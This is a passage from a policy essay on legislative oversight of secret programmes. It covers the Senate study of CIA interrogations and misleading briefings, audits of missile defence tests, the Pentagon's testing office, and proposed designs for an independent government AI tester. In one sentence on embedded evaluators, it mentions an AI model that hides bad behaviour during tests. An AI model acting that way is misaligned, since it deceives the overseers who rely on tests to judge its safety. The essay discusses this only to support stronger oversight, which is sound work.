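The study grew out of a smaller inquiry. In December 2007 *The New York Times* revealed that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations. Michael Hayden, CIA director since 2006, told the committee that cables from the time were "a more than adequate representation" of the tapes, and he let a few staff read the cables. After they reported back, the committee's Republican vice chairman, Kit Bond, proposed comparing the agency's briefings with what staff could find out. In March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 for a full study of the programme, including whether officials had described it accurately to the committee.

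A small group of staff then read more than six million pages between early 2009 and late 2012, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. The records included cables from the prisons, intelligence reports, emails, contracts, interview transcripts and the materials officials had used to prepare briefings. If an official claimed that a technique had produced a lead, staff looked for the earliest document that mentioned the lead. The claim failed if the document was from before the technique was used or if the lead came from someone other than the detainee.

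The CIA insisted that Senate staff read the files in a building it leased, not in the Senate's secure offices. Higgins, a CIA official, told a court that the volume and sensitivity of the files made this necessary. He called the arrangement an "inter-branch accommodation" between the president's authority over secrets and Congress's authority to oversee. CIA contractors screened each document first, which Dianne Feinstein, chairman of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, described as slow and very expensive. The Republicans' minority views, which the committee published with the study, put the cost at more than $40 million. According to Feinstein (2014), in *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Study*, the full study has 6,700 pages and 38,000 footnotes. Only a summary of about 500 pages is public.

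Staff interviewed no CIA officials for the study. The Justice Department was investigating the destruction of the tapes, and in August 2009 it extended the inquiry to the interrogations. The CIA would not order employees to talk to the committee while they were at risk of prosecution. Staff instead used older interviews by the agency's inspector general and its oral history programme.

Republican senators took no part in the study, and six of the seven on the committee dissented from it, according to KEYT. They complained that it made no recommendations, although the terms of reference had called for some. MPR News' *Report says CIA misled Senate, White House on interrogation program* (2014) reports that they also cited John Brennan, who, before he became CIA director, had told their vice chairman that the summary was "not objective" and a "prosecutor's brief".

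The lack of interviews weakens some findings more than others. Documents from the time are usually better evidence of what happened than the later memories of people who fear prosecution, but they are worse evidence of what an official knew or intended. A gap in the files also doesn't prove that nothing happened. For example, staff found no record that any CIA officer had briefed President Bush on the specific techniques before April 2006, but Bush wrote in his memoir that he had approved them in 2002.

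Staff could probably have held some interviews after the Justice Department closed its inquiry in August 2012, more than three months before the committee approved the study and about two years before it published the summary. The committee did give the CIA a chance to correct its draft. The agency replied in June 2013, and its reply was the basis for discussions with staff about revisions, according to the CIA's *Note to Readers of The Central Intelligence Agency's Response* (2014).

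### Who heard about the techniques, and when

The CIA began using the techniques on its first detainee, Abu Zubaydah, on 4 August 2002, but did not tell the full Senate committee about them until four years later.

| Date | Who heard | What they heard |
|---|---|---|
| April 2002 | The Senate committee | The CIA had captured Abu Zubaydah; nothing about his location or coercive techniques |
| 4 September 2002 | Leaders of the House committee | The techniques, a month after the CIA started using them |
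| 27 September 2002 | The Senate committee's chairman, vice chairman and staff directors | The techniques; the only record is a one-paragraph CIA memo noting that the briefing took place |
| February 2003 | The Senate committee's new chairman and the staff directors | How important the techniques were |
| October and November 2005 | Selected Republican senators outside the committee | The programme, during negotiations over a law on the treatment of detainees |
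| March 2006 | The full Senate committee | Detention in general, with no list of techniques |
| 6 September 2006 | The full Senate committee and two staff directors | A list of the techniques without descriptions, hours before Bush announced the programme |
| April 2007 | All but one member and most of the committee's staff | Hayden's long testimony |

By the September 2006 briefing, 117 of the 119 known detainees had already entered CIA custody. The full committee could still influence what happened next, but it was too late to affect how the CIA had treated nearly all of them.

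It isn't clear that the law allowed such restricted briefings, because officials disagreed about whether the programme was a covert action. Hayden said in April 2009 that it "began life as a covert action", while Dennis Blair, then Director of National Intelligence, had told the Senate committee that it wasn't, according to Secrecy News (2009).

Officials also used the briefings as evidence that Congress approved. In July 2007 the Justice Department based part of a legal opinion on the CIA's claim that no member it had briefed wanted to stop the programme or called the techniques inappropriate. But Senator John McCain had told a CIA officer the previous September that sleep deprivation and waterboarding were torture, and Feinstein had written to Hayden that month that she couldn't understand why the agency needed the programme. Jay Rockefeller, in his additional views published by the Senate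 Select Committee on Intelligence, called his early briefings part of a "box checking exercise" that let the administration claim it had fully informed Congress.

### The 2009 list of briefings

Officials had mostly briefed the committee leaders orally, so nobody had a reliable account of what the leaders had heard. Their conflicting accounts became a public dispute in May 2009, when the CIA sent Congress a list of 40 briefings on the programme. According to the list, the leaders of the House intelligence committee learned on 4 September 2002 which techniques the agency had used on Abu Zubaydah. Nancy Pelosi, who attended as the committee's senior Democrat, replied that the briefers had told her they were not using waterboarding. Porter Goss, who attended as chairman and later ran the CIA, remembered being told that the agency would use the techniques.

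Bob Graham, who had chaired the Senate committee in 2002, proved that the CIA's records were wrong. The agency told him it had briefed him on four dates, but his detailed daily notebooks showed no briefing on three of those dates, and the CIA acknowledged that he was right. Leon Panetta, the CIA's director, told Congress that the agency's list of briefings relied on memos and officials' recollections, and that members would have to judge its accuracy for themselves.

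Staff working on the study later found another reason to distrust the CIA's record of the Pelosi briefing. Two days after the briefing, a CIA lawyer had deleted a sentence from the draft memo saying that those present had questioned whether the techniques would be legal if other countries used them. Jose Rodriguez, who ran the CIA's counterterrorism centre, replied "short and sweet" to the edited version. The official record therefore left out an objection, though the deletion doesn't prove that Pelosi was right about waterboarding.

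In April 2007 Hayden claimed in a written statement that the CIA had fully briefed the party leaders of both chambers and the leaders of the intelligence committees in 2002. The Senate committee found this inaccurate. emptywheel's *Michael Hayden Lied to SSCI on April 12, 2007* (2010) points to a CIA memo, addressed to Hayden the day before he testified, that listed the actual briefings. emptywheel concludes that he knew the statement was false, but the memo doesn't prove that he read it carefully.

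### Hayden's testimony beside the records

Hayden testified to the committee on 12 April 2007. An appendix to the study compares his statements with the CIA's own documents, and these are five of the main differences.

| Subject | Hayden's testimony | CIA records |
|---|---|---|
| Number of detainees | 97, of whom 30 had undergone the techniques | At least 118, of whom at least 38 had |
| Techniques | All came from a military school that trains troops to resist interrogation | The inspector general found that waterboarding at the school was so different as to be "almost irrelevant" |
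| Injuries | The school had used the techniques for about 50 years with "no significant injuries" | Waterboarding caused convulsions and vomiting; at least five detainees hallucinated during long sleep deprivation |
| Effectiveness | Abu Zubaydah "would not talk" before the techniques | He produced more intelligence reports in his first two months, before the techniques, than in the two months during and after them |
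| Objections | He wasn't aware that any CIA staff had expressed reservations | Staff had objected in August 2002, and some had been close to tears |

The number of detainees was wrong partly because the CIA kept poor records. In late 2003 officers in one country reported the "unsettling discovery" that they were holding people they knew very little about. In January 2009 a CIA officer told Hayden that a review had found at least 112 detainees, more than the 98 the agency was then reporting. More troublingly, the officer then emailed himself a note saying Hayden had instructed him to keep the number at 98. PBS reproduces part of the note. It is strong evidence because the officer wrote it the same day, but it is one person's account of a conversation, and staff didn't interview either man.

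Hayden's statement about injuries was about American trainees, so it could have been true. But the trainees were volunteers who knew the exercise would end. Before the CIA used the techniques on Abu Zubaydah, the head of the prison warned headquarters that he couldn't promise they would be as harmless for a man who believed this treatment would continue for the rest of his life. A senator who heard only about the school's safety record would have had a false impression of the risk.

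The dispute over the techniques' effectiveness is more complicated. The committee examined the 20 counterterrorism successes that the CIA had most often or most prominently credited to the techniques, and found every claim wrong in fundamental respects. Hayden testified that all 97 detainees had contributed to 8,000 intelligence reports, but the committee found that 34% of all detainees had produced none. Counting reports is only a rough guide, since one report may be worth more than a hundred others. The committee asked for a timeline linking reports to techniques, but the CIA declined because it considered that each report's value stood alone.

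Hayden's account of the capture of Hambali, an Indonesian militant, shows how checking dates can test such a claim. He testified that Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the planner of the September 2001 attacks, had disclosed that Majid Khan delivered money for Hambali's operatives. He said interrogators then confronted Khan, who named a contact, which led to Hambali. But Khan had already described the delivery and named the contact to a foreign government's interrogators, who were building a rapport with him. Mohammed confirmed the story only after officers confronted him with it. A separate CIA source then helped to find the contact. The head of the CIA branch for the region later said of the capture that "we stumbled over it".

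The CIA rejected the committee's finding that most of the information it gave about the programme's effectiveness was inaccurate, and the dissenting Republicans had no doubt that the programme had saved lives. They could be right that some detainees provided useful information after the CIA used the techniques on them. The committee's evidence is strongest against the narrower claim that the CIA couldn't have got particular leads any other way.

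Hayden may have answered honestly about objections, because staff had raised them almost four years before he arrived. In August 2002, members of the interrogation team wrote that two or perhaps three people were likely to ask for transfers, and questioned whether it was legal to continue. Headquarters told them to carry on, and Rodriguez instructed them to avoid "speculative language" about legality in cables.

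In its reply, the CIA conceded that Hayden's testimony contained "some inaccuracies" and that it should have prepared him better, especially on events before he became director. It found no evidence that he had meant to mislead anyone. Poor preparation is a plausible explanation for several of these errors, but it is a little harder to accept for the testimony as a whole, since every error in the table made the programme look smaller, safer or more useful. People who believe in a programme can make errors that all favour it without lying, because they are less likely to question good news.

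The testimony affected legislation. In December 2007, House and Senate negotiators voted to limit the CIA to the techniques in the Army's interrogation manual. Opponents cited Hayden's claims about the programme's effectiveness, but Congress passed the limit. Bush vetoed it in March 2008 and repeated CIA claims that the programme had stopped specific plots.

### How the errors arose

Some claims became stronger as they moved up from the field. In 2003 Hambali's brother, then in a foreign government's custody, identified a group of Malaysian and Indonesian students in Karachi who knew about his links to a militant organisation. CIA officers remembered other intelligence that al-Qaeda planned to use Malaysians in its next attacks, and came to regard the students as a "cell". In 2007 Hayden told senators that the CIA was "almost certain" the students were the men meant to fly hijacked planes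 into tall buildings on the West Coast. The senators heard this conclusion without the steps behind it, each of which may have seemed reasonable to the person who took it.

Other claims survived because nobody checked them. In 2005 the CIA told the Justice Department that its techniques had produced information about Jose Padilla, an American suspected of planning a radioactive "dirty bomb". Abu Zubaydah had given this information to FBI agents before the August 2002 interrogations. The department used the claim in a legal opinion without verifying it. In 2008 CIA staff drafted an answer for the committee that admitted the agency's lawyer had "simply inadvertently reported this wrong", but the CIA never sent it. In 2013 the agency defended the original claim, arguing that the committee was relying on an undocumented FBI message and one agent's memory. Whether the information came before the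 CIA used its techniques is somewhat debatable, because the agency had deprived Abu Zubaydah of sleep in spring 2002, before the Justice Department had approved any of them.

Senior CIA officials often didn't know what their staff were doing, so even an honest briefer could give a committee false information. In 2003 CIA leaders and lawyers told the inspector general that they knew little or nothing about operations at a prison code-named COBALT, which eventually held more than half of the detainees. Some thought nobody used the techniques there. In its reply to the study, the CIA (2013) conceded management failures at several levels. It also "fully" agreed that it had been unprepared and had lacked trained interrogators, but maintained that it had corrected most of the early lapses by 2003.

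Officials also gave answers that were true of current practice but omitted earlier practice. In November 2006 committee members asked about videotaping, and CIA witnesses testified that the agency did not videotape interrogations. They didn't mention that it used to, or that it had destroyed the tapes a year earlier. Hayden testified that interrogators needed more than 250 hours of training. The first course, in November 2002, had taken about 65 hours, and the officers who interrogated detainees before then had received no such training. Members can guard against this by asking whether the answer would have been different in any earlier year.

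The CIA deliberately limited what the committee could learn. In late 2002 Graham asked to send staff to the prisons. Officials discussed by email how to "get off the hook on the cheap" and delayed the next briefing until he had left the committee. In 2005 a CIA official wrote that a planned briefing would "shut Rockefeller up". The agency also told its staff at Guantánamo Bay not to brief visiting committee members about the prison it had run there. In its 2013 reply, the CIA denied that it had actively impeded oversight. Restricted briefings don't disprove that denial, because they were an accepted custom, but the emails about Graham and Rockefeller are hard to explain if it is true.

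Comparing briefings with the agency's files afterwards works well for catching inflated or unchecked claims, and it can uncover many omissions. It is much less useful if nobody recorded what was happening, and it is impossible if the agency refuses access to the files.

### The conflict over the committee's computers

Under the 2009 arrangement, committee staff had their own section of a computer network at the CIA's leased building. The agency's technicians were supposed to enter that section only to maintain the system. But Feinstein told the Senate in March 2014 that the CIA had removed about 870 documents or pages from the network in February 2010 and about 50 more that May. The agency had apologised in 2010.

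A more serious dispute concerned the Panetta review, a set of internal CIA summaries of the same files. Feinstein said the summaries supported some of the committee's findings and contradicted parts of the CIA's official reply. The CIA regarded them as private drafts that the committee had no right to see. It had some reason to ask questions, because committee staff had found the summaries on the network and taken a printed portion back to the Senate without the CIA's approval.

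In January 2014, however, CIA employees searched the committee's section of the network to find out how staff had obtained the review. The agency then reported the staff to the Justice Department for possible crimes. That July the CIA's inspector general concluded that five employees had improperly accessed the committee's files or helped others do so, and that the criminal referral relied on inaccurate information. Brennan, by then the director, apologised to the committee's leaders. The Justice Department declined to pursue either side. A review board recommended no punishments and found that the CIA and the committee had no common understanding of how to handle a suspected security incident.

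### What a check of AI briefings would need

AI tests should be easier to check than interrogations in one respect, because software can record every prompt, action and score automatically, whereas CIA officers chose what to put in a cable. But someone has to decide to keep those records before anyone disputes the result.

An investigator would need complete test logs that cover failed and discarded attempts, the tools the model had and how testers scored it. Storage cost is a weak reason to delete these logs, because an attempt that uses 100 million tokens produces very roughly 400 megabytes of text, and ten such attempts would fit on a cheap memory stick. The retention period should be long, since staff in 2009 needed records of interrogations from 2002.

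People whom the logs might embarrass should not be able to delete them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA chief says Congress not fully informed*, Hayden attributed the destruction of the tapes mainly to fears that a leak would expose undercover officers, while other officials said that legal liability was also a concern. Emails from 2005 show that CIA lawyers worried that a proposed commission would discover the tapes. The agency destroyed them the day after the Senate rejected the commission. To discourage similar destruction of logs, testers could give the committee a digital fingerprint of each one, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The committee could then check years later that a log was unchanged, without having held its contents.

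Someone also has to keep the exact version of the model, because a log records what the model did but can't be used to test whether it would do it again. Developers regularly replace and retire models, and government testers may never have had their own copy. Testing agreements could require the developer to keep each version for several years and notify the committee before deleting it. The developer should normally store it to avoid creating extra copies that someone could steal.

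Investigators would also need the drafts of a briefing, not only the final slides, and the name of each person who made a change. Staff learned about the deleted sentence on legality only because the CIA had kept the emails. In its 2013 reply, the agency made a similar but narrower recommendation, that its congressional office record every interaction with Congress and what it covered. If drafts are kept, officials who expect senators to read them may write less candidly or discuss problems only by phone. Congress could reduce this effect by opening drafts only after a committee votes to investigate.

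The terms of access should be in writing before the first test. They should state where staff will read the records, who controls the computers, whether internal reviews count as records, and who investigates a suspected breach. They should also give staff a right to interview the testers, which would fill the largest gap in the CIA study. Companies would have to accept the same terms in their agreements with the government, so a nondisclosure clause couldn't block access to the logs.

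With these terms in place, a committee wouldn't need to spend years on every check. Each year its staff could pick ten claims at random from the agency's AI briefings and trace each to the logs. If one claim in ten were wrong, the staff would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>). Officials wouldn't know which claims the staff would choose, so they would have a reason to check all of them before the briefing.

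## Testers and auditors who report to the legislature

Committee staff can trace only a few of an agency's claims to the logs, and usually after legislators have heard them. Congress also relies on people outside a programme to audit or oversee the programme's tests and report what they find. These auditors and overseers have caught officials overstating results, though they have sometimes overstated results themselves. The White House can weaken those who work in the executive branch.

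### Missile defence tests

In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a shield against nuclear missiles that critics called Star Wars. The organisation that ran it depended on Congress for money, so it had reason to describe its tests favourably. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, later checked the organisation's claims about seven flight tests held between January 1990 and March 1992. The tests were of early interceptors meant to destroy missiles by hitting them at up to 30,000 miles an hour.

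The organisation claimed that five of the seven tests succeeded and two failed. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative* (1992) concluded that the organisation had inaccurately described some results of four of the tests.

| Test | Claim | What GAO found |
|---|---|---|
| KITE, first test | The cover protecting the sensor's window was effective | The test did not show this, though the window's cooling system worked |
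| ERIS, first test | The interceptor could pick out the right target | It did not do so, though the test met its planned goals |
| LEAP | Details of altitude and the target's position | The details were inaccurate, though the test met its goals |
| Brilliant Pebbles, later test | 90% successful, and the first phase of testing was complete | Both claims were overstated, and officials had reduced the test's objectives |

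Most of these tests achieved something, so the errors were mainly about how much they achieved. The ERIS error was still serious because an attacker would probably send decoys along with real warheads, and a shield that can't tell them apart may waste its interceptors. The 90% figure was misleading because a success rate means little if officials can first choose easier objectives.

GAO's details also cast some doubt on the organisation's count of failures. One KITE interceptor exploded at ignition, the first Brilliant Pebbles test failed because of a data transmission fault, and the second ERIS interceptor missed its target. Those are three failures, so the organisation apparently counted one of them, probably the miss, as a success. GAO did not include the miss among its four cases because the Army had explained it accurately.

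A more serious allegation concerned a 1984 test. In 1993 *The New York Times*, quoting four former Reagan administration officials, reported that the programme had rigged the test and faked data, misleading Congress and the Soviet Union. The *Los Angeles Times* relayed the account in *Congress, Soviets Fooled on 'Star Wars,' Paper Says*. Members of Congress asked GAO to investigate.

GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) found that the interceptor had hit its target, and that it had steered by its own infrared sensor, not by a beacon on the target. But the Defense Department had earlier planned to make near misses look like hits, so that the Soviet Union would overestimate American missile defences. Officials never told Congress about the plan, which was in place for the first two of the four tests in the series. They dropped it before the third.

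They also didn't tell Congress that they had made the target in the 1984 test easier for the infrared sensor to see. GAO considered the change to the target reasonable, because engineers weren't sure how well the sensor would work, and it concluded that the department had not misrepresented the test. That conclusion seems fair for the collision itself. But a legislator who heard only that the interceptor had hit its target could easily have assumed it would find an ordinary warhead just as well.

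GAO's 1992 report came six months after the last test it covered, early enough to affect the next budget. The 1994 report came ten years after the test it covered, and by then the government had invested about $30 billion in the Strategic Defense Initiative. An auditor who waits for a request may settle a dispute too late to influence the spending.

Auditors also have to find out who did the original checking. Boeing and TRW reported that they had met their main objectives in a later missile defence test, in June 1997, despite some sensor abnormalities. According to GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002), the government's project office had relied on Boeing to oversee TRW, which was Boeing's subcontractor. An AI agency that accepts a developer's summary of tests by the developer's contractor would be in a similar position.

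### The Pentagon's testing office

Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E, a name also used for the director's office) in 1983. Before then, the officials who bought weapons also oversaw their testing, and some of those weapons later worked badly in the field. A letter from members of both armed services committees cites the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam and gives the Senate vote as 91 to 5 (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

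An operational test is a field test of a weapon under realistic combat conditions, by the kind of troops who would use it. The military services run these tests, while DOT&E approves the plans, watches the tests and evaluates the results. The U.S. Code gives the director several protections:

- The president appoints the director with the Senate's consent, and must give both chambers the reasons for any removal.
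- The director can see any Defense Department record needed for the work and can send observers to any operational test.
- The director can go straight to the Secretary of Defense without anyone's approval, and is independent of the officials who buy weapons.
- Congress receives the director's annual report at the same time as the secretary. The services may comment on it, but they can't hold it up by replying late.
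- The director must answer any committee's request for information about operational testing.

Before each major weapon enters full production, the director also reports whether its tests were adequate and whether it is effective and suitable for combat. An early version of the law required Congress to receive this report in "precisely the same form and with precisely the same content" as the secretary did. The secretary could add comments but not change the text. No similar rule covers the results of government AI tests.

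### Whether the office made a difference

The best evidence in favour of DOT&E comes from GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997), which examined 13 weapon programmes. DOT&E had expanded the testing of eight of them, often over the objections of the military services.

DOT&E insisted on a large parachute drop from the C-17 transport aircraft before the decision on full production, although the Air Force saw no need for one. The test confirmed that turbulence behind aircraft flying in close formation could collapse parachutes and kill paratroopers. By 1997 the Army had still not approved mass drops of troops from C-17s in close formation.

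DOT&E also required soldiers to carry the Javelin anti-tank missile a realistic distance before they fired it. Some missiles then failed to leave the launch tube because of a badly designed restraining pin, and the Army redesigned the part. In all, the Army made more than 50 design changes to the Javelin after its initial operational test in 1993, and argued that technical tests were enough to show it was still suitable for combat. DOT&E insisted on another operational test before full production. AI developers also change their models after testing, and an independent tester could decide which changes call for a new test.

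GAO called DOT&E's independence, and its resulting authority to report directly to Congress, the "foundation of its effectiveness". But the office could not stop the department from buying a weapon that had performed badly in testing. Programme officials supported the office's mission but often thought the extra tests were not worth the time and money.

An earlier review, GAO's *Weapons Testing* (1988), was much more critical. It compared DOT&E's reports on six weapons with the evidence. Every report to Congress that GAO reviewed contained incomplete or inaccurate statements, and most contained both. The errors consistently made the tests or the weapons look better than they were. GAO found no evidence that DOT&E had changed three of the six production decisions, and its influence on the other three was doubtful at best.

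The office was new at the time, with no permanent director until April 1985 and generally too few staff in its first years, so it may have improved as it grew. But the 1997 review looked mainly at whether DOT&E had improved the tests, which doesn't establish that its reports to Congress had become accurate. The legal protections allowed the office to contradict the services but couldn't make it do so. Congress found out about the inaccurate reports because a second body, outside the Defense Department, checked the office's work.

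### Restricted reports and staff cuts

A tester that reports directly to Congress may still tell the public less over time. Since 1994 the law has required an unclassified version of any DOT&E annual report that is classified. But that version could still contain "controlled unclassified information", which officials may refuse to publish. In 2022 Congress required a version free of any such controls. POGO once wrote to the director about reports that the office planned to issue only a classified edition, but the office denied this.

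The requirement has not guaranteed that the reports are easy to find. By 31 July 2026 the department had removed all the unclassified annual reports from DOT&E's website, according to the Office of Senator Warren. They included the most recent one, DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), which is dated March, after the legal deadline of 31 January. The official who signed it was performing the director's duties without holding the post.

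By then the office had also lost much of its staff. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its civilian staff to 30. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), cited an internal review that found redundant and non-essential functions. He expected to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025). Former officials told Defense One that the office's second opinions might get worse but safety might not suffer.

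Sources differ on the size of the office before the cut. Warren and her colleagues give 126 authorised civilian posts, citing slides in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), but the rows of a table in the same report add up to 89. Defense One counted 94 employees. All three sources give 30 civilian posts after the cut, and GAO's table shows an increase to 45 by January 2026.

The number of programmes that DOT&E oversees fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Staff told GAO that they each had more programmes to watch, some in fields they didn't know, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. They may have overstated the danger because their own office had shrunk, and GAO acknowledged that the changes had streamlined some processes. Other effects are easier to verify. The office lost access to test data for about two months because the department had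 stopped the work of the contractor that held it. The office also lost some of its secure workspace, which made it harder to oversee classified programmes.

The military services may also be able to avoid DOT&E's oversight. In 2024 the office received $10.6 million to oversee more of the programmes on a faster purchasing track, but by February 2026 it oversaw only 15 of roughly 110, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). DOT&E staff worried that the services could choose this track to escape some tests.

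All of this happened without a change in the director's legal powers. The law already entitled the office to "sufficient" staff, and after the cuts Congress also required the secretary to request enough money for the office. Warren and her colleagues argue that the department is not meeting that requirement. A law for an AI tester would be harder to evade if it set a minimum budget and required the tester to keep its own copies of the logs.

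### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress once had its own technical advisers, whom no president could cut. It created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, under a board of six senators and six representatives split equally between the parties. OTA did not test weapons, but it studied whether missile defence could work, and some of its staff and contractors could see classified material.

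In 1984 OTA published an unclassified paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, later Secretary of Defense, who had seen classified information on the missile defence programme. He thought a near-perfect shield was so unlikely that it should not guide public expectations or policy. The programme's head asked OTA to withdraw the paper. OTA had outside experts review it, then refused.

A longer OTA study in 1988 warned of a significant chance that the shield would fail catastrophically when first used in war. Nobody could test its software under realistic conditions beforehand. The public version omitted several chapters after long negotiations with the Defense Department over what OTA could publish. Congress had its own experts on a classified subject, but the department they were criticising still influenced how much other people could read.

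OTA closed in September 1995, after the new Republican majority in Congress removed its funding to save about $22 million a year. Critics thought its studies took too long and duplicated work that others could do. Supporters replied that few other sources were both expert and answerable to Congress. Belonging to Congress protects an adviser from the White House, but legislators can still defund it if they dislike its conclusions or want to save money. GAO has since taken on some of OTA's work and set up a dedicated science and technology team in 2019.

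### What auditors can see in intelligence agencies

If the NSA keeps the most important AI tests, Congress also needs auditors who can examine the NSA. Inspectors general investigate an agency from within and report to both its head and Congress. The CIA's inspector general can legally question any employee and see any record the job requires. The director can stop an inquiry to protect vital national security interests, but must explain the decision to the intelligence committees within seven days. This is a sensible compromise for secret work because the committees at least learn that the director blocked an investigation.

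GAO has a broad legal right to federal records, but it can't sue for records about activities the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. In 2011 the Director of National Intelligence issued a directive on GAO's access, as Congress had required. It tells agencies to cooperate with GAO in general but largely denies auditors access to core intelligence work, such as collection operations, analysis and funding.

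It isn't clear whether testing a company's AI model counts as core intelligence work, so NSA lawyers could plausibly argue that GAO has no right to see the tests. Congress could settle this by listing such tests among the things GAO may audit.

Legislators haven't always used the access they have. In 2008 the head of GAO told a Senate subcommittee that GAO still had office space at the NSA but wasn't using it, because nobody in Congress was asking for audits there. GAO can review secret subjects when members ask. For example, a classified GAO review found that the Pentagon and weapons makers had overstated how well guided bombs and Tomahawk missiles worked in the 1991 Gulf War, the Los Angeles Times reported after the review was declassified.

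Inspectors general have had less job security since January 2025, when President Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Defense Department's. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general. There is no proof that any of their successors has softened a report. But an inspector general who could lose her job without notice has a reason to avoid findings the White House would dislike, and legislators can't tell whether a report without such findings is accurate or overly cautious. By contrast, the head of GAO serves a 15-year term, and the president can't dismiss him.

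### Four designs for an AI tester

Congress could leave AI testing with CAISI or the NSA, create by statute a tester that reports directly to Congress, or rely on accredited outside evaluators. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Design | Access | Expertise | Independence from the developer | Independence from the White House | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, in Commerce | Good while companies agree | Good, but a small staff | Weak | Weak | Fair |
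| NSA | Good while companies agree; also knows about foreign threats | Very good on hacking, less so on biology | Fair | Weak | Very good |
| Statutory tester | Very good if testing is compulsory | Takes years to build | Good | Fair | Good, if it uses existing secure sites |
| Accredited outside evaluators | Potentially the deepest | Good, but few qualified people | Weak if the company selects and pays them | Good | Varies |

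**CAISI** already has testers and agreements with the main companies, but the companies may leave, and the administration can redirect CAISI at will, as its halted publications and changes of leadership in 2026 showed. Establishing CAISI in statute would help limit the administration's control. In 2024 committees in both chambers approved bills to establish its predecessor in law, but Congress passed neither. The Congressional Research Service also lists a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, that would outline assessment frameworks and security testing for frontier models. A statute that only named CAISI's duties would not be enough, because DOT&E had such a statute when it lost most of its civilian posts.

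**The NSA** is the natural agency to run tests that depend on secret knowledge of hacking, but it has other interests in the models. According to the Congressional Research Service, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The Senate Intelligence Committee says that section 701 of S. 4615 would also have the NSA's AI security centre run a three-year pilot to share intelligence about threats with frontier developers. Both goals are reasonable, but an agency that wants to use a model and works closely with its maker is in much the same position as the weapons buyers who oversaw their own tests before 1983.

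**A statutory tester** could borrow most of its rules from DOT&E. The law could let it see every test record, send observers to tests run by the NSA and the companies, and give Congress the same report as the president on the same day. The law would also need to require developers to take part, because the government doesn't own commercial models the way the Defense Department owns the weapons DOT&E tests. Without that requirement, the new office would depend on developers' voluntary cooperation as much as CAISI does.

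The president could probably still dismiss the head of such an office. Recent Supreme Court decisions have strengthened the president's power to remove officials, so a fixed term might not survive a lawsuit. A duty to report results within days would give more protection than a fixed term, because Congress would have the findings before a dismissal. Congress could also prevent the president from dismissing the tester by putting the office in the legislative branch, beside GAO. But the NSA might share less with the office there, and Congress could close it, as it closed OTA.

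**Outside evaluators** gained some support in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that they should work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. Embedded evaluators could see how a developer trained its model and what its internal tests found, which a government tester with only the finished model can't. That access may be necessary to detect a model that hides bad behaviour during tests.

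A company that invites evaluators can limit what they see or publish. METR accepted such a limit when it let OpenAI approve its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. Accreditation could reduce the problem if the accrediting body, rather than the company, assigned the evaluators and set their terms. Those terms should include the right to send findings to Congress without the company's approval. The evaluators would need security clearances to compare what they saw with the NSA's results.

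The designs work best together. A small statutory office could collect the NSA's classified results and the embedded evaluators' findings, run its own tests where they disagreed, and report to the committees. GAO could then audit a sample of the office's reports every year or two, since the 1988 review showed that an independent tester can also mislead Congress. The main drawback is that each body could assume that another had checked a result, so the law should make one official responsible for the final report.

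### Cost, speed and leaks

A new tester with a budget the size of UK AISI's would cost roughly $80 million a year, which is small by the standards of defence spending. Skilled staff would be harder to find than money, because the few people who can do the work could also work for the companies, CAISI or the NSA. A new office that hired its testers from CAISI would make testing more independent but add very little capacity.

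Developers will also object to delay, and some delay is likely. Weapons programmes have made the same complaint for decades, though POGO's *Congressional Watchdog Confirms Weapon Testing Benefits* (2015) argues that a GAO report proved industry critics wrong about the cost and delay of realistic testing. POGO supports strong testing, so it may read the report too favourably. The comparison is also imperfect, because a month's delay matters much more for an AI model that a rival may overtake within months than for a fighter aircraft that takes twenty years to develop. To limit delay, the tester could observe the government's existing review instead of starting another one afterwards. It could also send Congress provisional results before release and finish the slower tests later.

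The objection about leaks is strongest for model weights, but for most purposes the tester doesn't need its own copy. Its staff could work on the developer's computers or at an NSA site and keep only the logs and results. Logs can also be dangerous if they record how a model carried out an attack, so the office would have to store the most dangerous ones in a classified compartment. Fewer experts could then check them, and the office would need enough secure rooms for its staff, which DOT&E lost in 2025.

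## When a briefing is wrong: dissent, whistleblowers, correction and penalties

Auditors may take years to find an error that people inside an agency noticed within days. James Clapper, then the Director of National Intelligence, gave a false answer at a Senate hearing in March 2013. Members of the committee knew it was false, and his staff soon did too, but he didn't correct it publicly for more than three months.

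### Clapper's answer to Wyden

In summer 2012 the NSA's director told a conference that it was "completely false" that the agency had dossiers on millions of people. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, knew from secret documents that the NSA was collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk and wanted a clearer public answer. According to his office's *Wyden Statement Responding to Director Clapper's Statements About Collection on Americans* (2013), he sent his question to the office of James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, a day before the hearing so that Clapper could prepare.

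At the public hearing on 12 March 2013, Wyden asked Clapper for a yes-or-no answer on whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all" on millions of Americans. Clapper replied, "No, sir," then added "not wittingly" and said the agency might collect some inadvertently.

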